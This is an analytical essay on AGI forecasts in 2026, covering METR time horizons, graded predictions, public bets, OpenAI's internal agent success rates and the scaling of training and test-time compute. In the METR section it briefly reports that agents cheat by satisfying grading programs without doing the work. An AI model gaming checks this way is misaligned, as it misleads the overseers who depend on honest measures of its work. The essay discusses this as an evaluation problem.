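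In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. One more doubling in ten months would have brought it to 24 hours, but horizons had lately been doubling about every four months. In early March, Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) withdrew the forecast and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

The new measurement had a wide interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra relied more on the results on individual tasks. METR had 19 tasks that would take a person over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably.

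She doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check her new guess. METR later estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Mythos at about 16 hours, within the range she had abandoned, but it had too few long tasks to rule out a much higher figure. Very long horizons are also harder to interpret, because most big software projects can be divided into pieces that take a few weeks. Agents that could do each piece might suddenly score horizons of years without a matching gain in ability. A 100-hour horizon would therefore be weaker evidence for AGI by 2028 than it seemed when the record was five hours.

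In January Cotra also listed five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones at 20%. Those odds imply five successes on average. By mid-August AI had clearly done two of the tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably also made a simple story game, and had arguably produced mathematics worthy of a top journal. It was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, progress was a little ahead of schedule, and Cotra judged that AI was mastering tasks 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She declined to automatically bring forward her forecasts for more extreme milestones, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

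### Forecasts that were too fast

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025, then 20 months away. On 31 August 2026 he said AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, then 16 months away. Marcus (2026) says in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that he offered to bet Musk a million dollars each time and got no reply.

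AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks some of the most prominent public predictions about AI. Five had come due by September, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four that failed were Musk's claim about 2025, Sam Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce that year, Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code, and Hinton's prediction about radiologists.

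Amodei made his claim in March 2025 and expected it to come true within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades a dozen forecasts about 2025, marks it false "in the relevant sense", because a count of lines of code is a poor measure of who did the work. Although the claim included a number and a date, there was no agreed way to measure it.

More deadlines fall at the end of this month. In 2025 Emad Mostaque thought that within a year AI could probably do any job done at a screen better, faster and more cheaply than a person. David Patterson said there was "zero chance" that AGI, meaning AI capable of doing all jobs, would not arrive by the end of 2026. Agents that complete a quarter of professionals' assignments fall far short of both forecasts. A forecaster who says "zero chance" also cannot learn from evidence, since no evidence can change a probability of zero.

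These results seem to contradict Todd's, partly because the forecasts were collected differently. LEAP asks its panel set questions, while the other two collections consist of notable public claims, and people who volunteer a claim about next year usually expect something dramatic. The subjects also differ. Panels underestimated how quickly test scores and revenue would rise, while most of the failed claims were about AI taking over people's work.

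A tally of hits and misses also doesn't show how close a forecast came. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That counts as a miss, but AI solved one nine months later. The surveyed researchers' median forecast was off by about 28 years.

### The sceptics' wagers

Sceptics have set tests as well. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022), Marcus listed five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029, including following the plot of a film, working as a competent cook in any kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert. He would lose if AI managed three. Two years later he added that a single system had to do all three. That is a reasonable reading of "general", but the requirement would have been more convincing if he had included it from the start.

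On 30 December 2024 he agreed a fuller version with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by that date. The tasks are:

- following a new film
- answering questions about a new novel
- writing newspaper-quality obituaries without invented facts
- learning almost any new video game within hours
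- writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- writing a Pulitzer-calibre book
- writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay
- making a Nobel-calibre discovery
- converting mathematical proofs into a form that software can check

A panel of judges will decide the bet. They may count a task that nobody has attempted if AI could do it with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Brundage staked $20,000 against $2,000, which makes sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning.

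In September Marcus put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero", which looks too low. *2025 in AI predictions* said that AI could perhaps pass the reading test by the end of 2025, and since then AI has finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours and written very long machine-checked proofs. But Brundage can lose only two of the ten tasks, and three of them call for a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Since AI's writing is still weak, he will probably lose the first two of these and need the Nobel-level discovery and all seven other tasks. Mowshowitz's *AI #191* reports that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make such a discovery by 2027. Even if they are right, it would count only if humans had little or no involvement.

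Brundage could therefore lose even if AGI had arrived, because most skilled people can't win a Pulitzer either. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and thinks Brundage has a 15% chance of winning if it does and a 1% chance if it doesn't. A win for Brundage would raise the forecast to 94%, while a win for Marcus would lower it only to 46%. A win for Marcus would barely change a ten-year forecast.

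In an early snapshot of the Metaculus forecasting question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance. On a related question, they gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of the feats he had proposed before 2030. They therefore agreed with Marcus about 2027 but did not share his doubts about the rest of the decade.

Yarrow Bouchard made a simpler prediction in 2025: on 1 January 2030 there will be no AGI, and it will still not be imminent. One of Bouchard's reasons no longer holds. The best models then scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, which Bouchard called a low bar, but the winning competition system has since scored 91.25%. Bouchard had also said that even a perfect score would not show AGI, so this result does not refute the prediction, which has three years to run. If it comes true, every forecast of AGI in 2027 or 2028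 will have failed. A ten-year forecast could still be right if there were no AGI in 2030, but that would be less likely if AGI did not look close either.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2026) describes his bet with Greg Colburn that the world will not end by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Colburn $250 in advance, since Colburn could not collect after the world ended, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by that date. A win for Caplan would not show anything about when AGI will come, because AGI could arrive in 2028 and leave everyone alive.

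### What made a test informative

In July 2026 several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year earlier every model had failed the hardest problem. The test had a date, a threshold and an established way of marking the answers, yet the result gave neither side a reason to change its mind. Cotra had already put the chance of success on the hardest problem at 80%, and Newman's slow scenario also included increasingly impressive results on self-contained problems with definite answers. If the chance of a perfect score was 80% with AGI arriving by 2028 and 75% without it, the result should raise a 50% forecast of AGI by 2028 to only 52%.

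ARC-AGI-3 was more informative because Chollet had said beforehand what a rapid rise in scores would mean, and he changed his forecast when scores did rise rapidly. In newsletter remarks that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus called GPT-6 Astra impressive and took it as vindication because the model had built symbolic descriptions of the world as it worked. He has argued for such symbols for years and may be right about why Astra succeeded. But a low score would have fitted his doubts about language models just as well, so the result could hardly have counted against his view.

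Two readers who commented on Newman's list came closer to a good test. One gave a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would make researchers at a leading company as productive as if they worked ten times as fast. The other thought that AI short of AGI could at most double their productivity, because research has to wait for computing power and for the judgement of senior staff. These expectations differ enough that even a rough measurement could show which was closer. Cotra recently estimated a factor of four to nine for Anthropic, well above the second reader's limit. But that estimate depends on METR's uncertain figure, and the readers had not agreed on whose measurement would settle the matter.

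The first reader suspected that even a tenfold gain would not change Newman's expectations for 2030 much, because Newman was looking for new breakthroughs. A result can help decide between one pair of views but not another, so it helps to ask both sides for their probabilities before the test.

Even a well-specified bet can be uninformative if its threshold is badly placed. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus (not the cognitive scientist), set revenue thresholds for a crash by the end of 2026. One was Nvidia's data-centre revenue falling below $8.5 billion in a quarter. AI companies could have a terrible year without Nvidia's sales falling nearly that far. The two bettors also agreed that AI would develop more gradually than in *AI 2027*, so neither result would settle much about AGI.

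### The objection that these were only benchmarks

Most of the forecasts that underestimated the pace of progress were about test scores. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that companies can often game these scores, and that high scores are not the same as the real-world flexibility people mean by general intelligence. If they are right, Todd's results show that forecasters misjudged benchmarks but are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

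The record partly supports this objection, since claims about AI replacing workers mostly failed while benchmark scores rose sharply. But superforecasters also underestimated revenue, and the $100 billion a year that customers pay suggests that AI is useful for more than passing tests. In mathematics, benchmark scores were a better sign of ability than even Todd, a sympathetic observer, had thought. He had expected a gap between answering FrontierMath's questions, which have known answers, and solving problems that nobody had solved, but AI did both within about a year. The objection is therefore weak for mathematics and much stronger for work whose results a computer can't check.

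Forecasts about specific pieces of real work avoid the objection. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a staff member estimated when AI would be able to do parts of the job, counting a task as done only if the result was good enough to use. The staff member gave AI a 5% chance of being able to analyse data and write a publishable article about it by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around the start of 2029, allowing for two rounds of comments from colleagues. For moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, the estimates were 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by mid-2028. When the staff member tried this second task with an AI agent, it handled the footnotes badly.

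Epoch's writer can repeat these tests in an afternoon with each new model. If AI still couldn't publish an article with its footnotes intact at the end of 2028, it would be very hard to argue that AGI had arrived, whatever its benchmark scores. A ten-year forecast would still have most of its time left.

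## Whether success on benchmarks carries over to real work

The best AI models can complete benchmark tasks that would take an engineer a day or more. If they could do the same with an engineer's ordinary work, AGI by 2028 would be much more plausible. Outsiders had little data on this until September 2026, when OpenAI began publishing how often AI succeeds at tasks its own researchers give it. Google has published similar figures. At both companies, the tasks that AI completes reliably are far shorter than METR's results would lead one to expect. A forecast depends most on whether AI's performance on real work only lags its benchmark performance or is also improving more slowly.

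### METR's results since 2025

METR's later measurements show faster growth than the seven-month doubling that Kwa and colleagues reported in 2025.

| METR's measurement | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

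Some of the change comes from METR's choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR removed 15 tasks and added 73, for a total of 228, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models had not changed. Largely as a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

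By spring the best models could complete so many of these tasks that METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks that take people far longer.

Another problem with long tasks is finding out how long they take. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Errors in those estimates distort the growth rate because they mostly affect recent models. A doubling time of 131 days means 5.6 doublings in two years. If the estimates were twice the true length and had added one doubling that never happened, the true doubling time would be about 160 days, which is still shorter than seven months.

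The margins of error on horizon estimates are wide enough to hide a change in the pace of progress. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of the previous leader, which was only two months older. But the estimate was too uncertain to show whether progress had sped up.

Agents also cheat, for instance by satisfying the program that grades a task without doing the work. METR searches for this with AI models and keywords, and several people then check the suspicious attempts. Any cheating they miss makes the measured horizon too long. A grading program is probably easier to fool than a colleague who has to use the result, so undetected cheating would make AI look better on the benchmark than it is at real work.

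Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark is almost no guide to whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people and that its tasks are unrealistic. A computer scores all of them, none requires working with anyone else, and mistakes have consequences in only a few.

The objection about the people applies more to the length of the horizons than to their growth, because METR compares every model with the same human times. The objection about the tasks is more serious, because companies train their models on this kind of problem. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored by automatic tests. It also found similar growth in several other fields, though the lengths of the horizons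 differed greatly.

Progress on the benchmark is also uneven, so a few months of it is a poor test of any forecast. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) compared GPT-5 with a fast scenario in which 50% horizons would already have reached eight hours. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). A reader replied that the steepest curve in *AI 2027* required four hours by the end of the year, and doubted that any model would reach that in time.

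The reader was right. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result late that year, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. Its 50% horizon was more than double GPT-5's, but reliability had hardly improved. In early 2026, Anthropic's Mythos reached about four hours at 80%, according to *The Real World vs the Graphs* by the technology writer Ramez Naam. The 80% horizon had barely changed for months, then grew about ninefold in roughly half a year.

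### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that success on the tasks OpenAI's researchers hand to AI had generally risen since January, but that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI uses an AI agent to judge whether each task succeeded, and leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

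A November report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

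The rates differ greatly by kind of work. Most of the rates below come from OpenAI's report, and those for technical questions and environments come from the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
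| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Broader categories show a similar spread. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The low figure for serving code is surprising because programming is these models' strongest area on benchmarks. One likely reason is that serving code has to fit a large system specific to the company and keep working under heavy use, whereas a benchmark problem usually includes everything the agent needs to know.

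These averages depend heavily on what researchers choose to delegate. If half of an agent's tasks are monitoring, at 79%, and half are serving code, at 25%, the overall rate is 52%. If researchers then trust the agent with more of the difficult work, so that serving code makes up 70% of its tasks, the rate falls to 41% even though the agent is no worse. Researchers might instead learn which tasks suit agents and delegate more of those, which would raise the rate without any improvement in the agent. OpenAI warns that the mix may have changed but hasn't shown in which direction.

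The figures don't measure work that researchers keep for themselves. In September, high-level planning still made up a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents produced. A company could therefore report a success rate near 100% while people still made every important decision.

Google DeepMind published a chart much like OpenAI's when it released its Gemini Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so it can show how far performance on real work lags behind performance on the benchmark, but not whether the gap is widening.

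### The size of the gap

Naam calculates from these data that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He also estimates the models' METR horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Those horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, or 33 and 41 times longer. The task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times too long by the same measure.

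Naam has already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools that agents use. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to succeed at 80% overall, which cuts the 80% horizon by more than half on a typical METR curve. The right correction is uncertain, but Naam reports that it makes little difference to his conclusions. That is plausible, since correcting by a factor of two or three would still leave a gap of more than tenfold.

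Differences in how long people take could explain much more of the gap. METR counts a task as two hours long if a new employee or outside contractor could do it in two hours. Someone who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's 16 minutes is the time an insider would take, it could correspond to as much as 160 minutes on METR's scale, which would shrink the gap from 33-fold to about threefold. But OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take, so it is unclear how much of this correction applies.

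The correction also matters less for forecasting than for comparing charts. An AI that replaced OpenAI's researchers would first have to learn what these insiders know about the company's systems, then do their work. Naam is therefore right that anyone who treats benchmark hours as hours of an experienced employee's work will badly overestimate today's models.

A gap between benchmarks and real work matters less if it stays constant. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real work would be 18 months behind the benchmark. Someone who had ignored the gap and expected AGI at the end of 2027 would have to move the date to mid-2029. That delay would refute a 2027–2028 forecast but barely affect a ten-year one.

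Forecasters who had already allowed for the gap between benchmarks and real work should not subtract it again. In April Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year on METR's scale, or about 2,000 working hours. Dividing by 33 converts that to about 60 hours of real work at OpenAI. Getting from nine benchmark hours to 2,000 takes just under eight doublings, as does getting from 16 real minutes to 60 real hours. That would take until early 2029 at 3.6 months per doubling, or until 2031 at seven months.

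Slower growth would count much more against short-timeline forecasts, and Naam argues that growth is slower. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened far less between June and October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* implied.

Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's published rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks, gives a 50% horizon of roughly 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, slower than METR's latest figure but faster than its original one. This suggests that AI performance on real work has been improving quickly, at least when measured at 50% success.

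The same calculation can't establish how the 80% horizon changed, because agents never came near an 80% success rate on tasks of two hours or more. If March's 13% had been 16%, the estimated 80% horizon for that month would drop from 13 minutes to three, and growth would look rapid instead of slow. Naam's estimate is more trustworthy because it uses data on shorter tasks, but it covers only four months. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow 2.2-fold in that time, and a modest change in what researchers delegated could hide a gain of that size. METR's own 80% horizon stalled for about as long in late 2025 before rising sharply.

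There is good evidence that the gap is large, but so far only weak evidence that it is widening. Another year of monthly figures should show whether the slow growth at 80% was temporary. OpenAI could make the figures much more informative by keeping a set of tasks from October 2026 out of its training data and giving the same set to each new model. This would remove the uncertainty about delegation.

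### Tests of judgement

Researchers also have to decide what is worth trying and recognize when a result is good. METR tested the first skill by having models design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas the models of a year ago were clearly below it. The two statements do not fully agree, but together they suggest quick improvement from a low starting point. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

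Hong tested six recent models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. When graded by hand against the employee standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's capabilities index. The index is evidently a poor guide to which of two leading models will do better work in a particular office.

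An employee would still have to find and fix what was wrong with work that averaged 82%. The models were little help with that, because they preferred their own output to better work by people. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the important findings. Epoch is a single employer with demanding standards, and a handful of its tasks can't represent all skilled work. Still, AGI would have to match skilled people like its staff.

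*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the choice of research direction on its own. Models judged which proposal was better in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

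With 92 pairs, chance alone moves a score by about five percentage points in either direction, so the best model's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The newer models' results also don't prove that judgement has got worse, but they make it unlikely that any of these models is close to 77%. The test is also limited because it measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would have worked. Comparing the models' choices with the results of finished projects would be better, though it would take years.

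A METR experiment on a real research project avoids that problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Improvements are easy to measure, but finding them takes judgement, and two leading contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to beat a record from March 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%. METR's very uncertain estimate is that human labour costs $2,500 per percentage point, so the same gain would have cost about $3,750 in labour.

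METR also estimated that hiring a person becomes the better deal at a budget between zero and $3,300, depending on the model. The two oldest models made no real progress and the two best did, so newer ones may well do better. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original.

Some OpenAI researchers have a similar impression of the agents they use every day. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), they complained that agents lack research taste and produce sloppy work that people must review closely before using it in a larger experiment. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay better than agents at generating ideas for much longer.

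This bears most directly on how Lifland and colleagues extrapolate research taste to predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If current models can hardly tell a good proposal from a bad one, their extrapolation probably starts too high. A ten-year forecast allows time for taste to improve from a much lower level.

### Results that would count against each forecast

OpenAI's and Epoch's tests are the easiest to set deadlines for, because both organisations can repeat them. For the first and last rows below, OpenAI would have to keep the mix of tasks roughly constant.

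| Result | 2027–2028 forecast | Ten-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027: agents complete fewer than half of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks without help | Strong evidence against | Weak evidence against |
| End of 2027: agents complete fewer than half of the tasks that involve writing serving code | Strong evidence against, unless another company is far ahead | Very weak evidence against |
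| End of 2028: the best model meets Epoch's employee standard on fewer than half of its tasks | Nearly a refutation | Moderate evidence against |
| End of 2031: agents still can't complete day-long tasks at OpenAI 80% of the time | Already refuted if AGI has not arrived | Strong evidence against |

A 50% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks is a modest threshold. If horizons at OpenAI kept doubling every five months, the success rate would rise from 35% to about two-thirds by the end of 2027. With a doubling time of seven months, it would still reach 57%. A rate below 50% would mean that doubling took more than ten months.

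A forecaster might give that outcome a 10% chance if AGI is going to arrive by the end of 2028 and a 35% chance if it isn't. The outcome would then lower a 50% forecast to 22%. For a ten-year forecast, the 10% might instead be 25%, because a slow year would leave plenty of time to recover, and the outcome would lower a 50% forecast only to 42%.

Serving code, the code that runs a company's models, matters because a superhuman AI researcher must be able to work without people even in its weak areas. OpenAI could not replace all its human researchers with AI systems that failed at most of this code. But it might still have an excellent AI mathematician or data analyst, so poor serving code would be weak evidence about AI's ability in other professions.

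Epoch's standard is a more direct test of AGI, because AGI should do most of the tasks Epoch gives its own staff well enough to satisfy Epoch. A model that met the standard on fewer than half of those tasks at the end of 2028 would almost certainly not be AGI. Setting the threshold at half allows for a few tasks that are unusually strict or badly specified.

The test of judgement in *TASTE* is too small to set a useful threshold. With 400 pairs of proposals, its margin of error would fall to about 2.5 percentage points. If the best score on this larger test were still near 60% at the end of 2027, that would be strong evidence against forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher that year. It would be weaker evidence against AGI by 2028, because most skilled jobs do not involve choosing research projects. The same score in 2032 would weaken a ten-year forecast that depends on AI directing its own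 research.

The deadline for day-long tasks tests whether continued growth can support the ten-year forecast. To get from Naam's 16 minutes to eight hours by the end of 2031, the length of tasks agents can complete would have to double about every 12 and a half months, a much slower rate than any METR has measured. If agents missed that deadline, faster progress on benchmarks would no longer be a good reason to expect AGI by 2036.

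Agents' time horizons on OpenAI's tasks would have to double about every three months, slightly faster than METR's latest benchmark trend, for agents to complete 80% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks by the end of 2027. If that happened on a fixed set of tasks, and performance on serving code no longer lagged far behind the rest, Naam's gap would be narrowing and a 2027–2028 forecast would deserve considerably more confidence.

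## Whether training, thinking time and agents can keep delivering gains

Agents will keep getting better at real work only if the methods that improved them keep producing gains. Todd found four still working in October 2026: larger training runs, reinforcement learning, test-time compute (computing power spent while a model works on a problem) and better tools. Each needs more computing power every year, so a short-timeline forecast depends on how much each increase improves agents and how long companies can afford the increases.

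### Larger training runs

A larger training run trains a model with more weights on more text. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the model's error in predicting text by about the same fraction, not counting the error that no amount of training can remove. In the past, better prediction has brought broader ability.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018. Runs can't lengthen forever, because at some point a company would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop lengthening. If they did, growth would fall from about fivefold to about threefold a year, unless companies added chips faster.

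Critics have already dismissed this method once. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports in late 2024 that larger runs no longer brought worthwhile gains, and disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a few months later. GPT-5 then used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but this didn't mean larger runs had stopped working. Epoch AI attributes the decrease partly to OpenAI's choice to spend more on the training that follows text prediction, which brought better returns at the time. Anthropic's Mythos, which costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, may be about five times larger, and Todd suggests that an unusually large run could explain its jump in ability. Anthropic could not repeat such an increase in size with every model.

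*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts that models will be trained with 100 to 400 times the compute of the best models in use when it was written, probably between 2029 and 2031. It expects funding for training to level off after that unless AGI has arrived. Data may run short sooner, because good human writing is finite and repeated training on the same text helps a model less each time.

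The clearest sign that larger training runs had stopped delivering gains would be a model trained with ten times its predecessor's compute that was hardly better at the same cost per answer. If two leading companies produced such models in 2027, that would be only moderate evidence against a 2027–2028 forecast, because the other methods might still be enough. It would be stronger evidence against a ten-year forecast that relies on the very large training runs around 2030.

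### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led a model to a correct answer, so the model can discover approaches that no text contains. But this training needs tasks whose answers can be checked reliably.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how the gains vary with spending. They trained models on mathematics problems, tested them on 1,000 problems they had held back, and fitted this curve:

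R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after training with computing power C. R₀ is its share at the start, A is the ceiling on that share, M is the computing power needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. Suppose a model starts at 21%, its ceiling is 61% and B is 1. It reaches 41% when C equals M, 57% with ten times as much computing power, and just under 61% with a hundred times as much, so the last tenfold increase adds only about three percentage points.

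The ceiling depends on the training recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and larger models also had higher ceilings. A plateau may therefore mean only that a company needs a better recipe. Khatri and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. But their main model was small and the test problems resembled the training problems, so the result is weak evidence about office work.

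Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that this method has become too expensive to take much further. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning needs a 10,000-fold increase to match a hundredfold increase in test-time compute. Ord combined this with older estimates of what larger training runs achieve:

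| Method | Increase needed for a gain like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Larger training runs | 100-fold |
| Test-time compute | 1,000-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000-fold |

Reinforcement learning was still cheap to scale up at first because companies started with so little of it. If it costs 1% as much as initial training, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by only 9%. The next tenfold increase raises it by 82%, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were close to spending as much on reinforcement learning as on initial training, and that perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability remained.

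Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's slopes come from a few data points on a company's charts, and that algorithms have probably improved since. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older one. Doubling Ord's slope would make reinforcement learning as effective as test-time compute for the same proportional increase in compute. This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 10,000, but it does less to answer the objection about cost. Once reinforcement learning accounts for most of the cost of training, scaling it up tenfold raises the total cost nearly tenfold, whatever the slope.

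*METR Time Horizons* used the same reasoning to predict that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing power, and that horizons would go back to doubling every seven months. METR's November figure for the doubling time was still 3.6 months. The slowdown did not come in 2026, though larger models and bigger budgets may have hidden a decline in what reinforcement learning contributes.

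If the doubling time returned to seven months during 2027 while spending kept rising, Ord would look right. That would be strong evidence against a 2027–2028 forecast built on the recent trend. It would weaken a ten-year forecast only modestly, because horizons that double every seven months still grow more than a thousandfold in six years.

### Test-time compute

A model with a larger token budget can reason for longer, test its work and start again after a mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that, on its cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 50 million tokens to 100 million therefore raises the success rate about as much as going from one million to two million.

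*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares successive models given the same tools and budgets on benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, and adds AISI's results on cybersecurity. Newer models usually gained more from large budgets, because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably. In one version of the main tests, the software told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. Employees rarely get such help, so the same models would probably do worse at work than in those tests.

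Larger token budgets help agents a lot when they can check their own work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, increased the length of cybersecurity tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time about sevenfold, from about two hours to 14. On a medical benchmark, where the models had no way to test their answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

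Thinking time cannot fully replace training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times the test-time compute to perform as well. In every period studied, performance stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens.

Ord's larger worry is the cost of thinking time. A company pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its customers, but thinking time adds to the cost of every answer. If most gains come from longer thinking, the best AI could become more expensive than the people it is supposed to replace.

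One reply is that the cost of any given ability falls quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. Eight months later GPT-5.2 needed about five million to match that score, at a third of the cost even though each token was more expensive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, an AI that cost ten times a human's wage at release would match the wage in 12 to 17 months. Epoch AI concedes that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small, cheap models do unusually well on them.

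The other reply is that longer tasks cost more whether a person or an agent does them. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour, and an agent does a one-hour task for $10. If the next model does a ten-hour task for $100, the agent's bill has risen tenfold but is still a tenth of the $1,000 the person would charge. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that gains like this can be repeated, but that gains which raise the agent's cost as a fraction of the human's cannot go on for long. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was repeatable, but the curves it drew to illustrate this use invented data.

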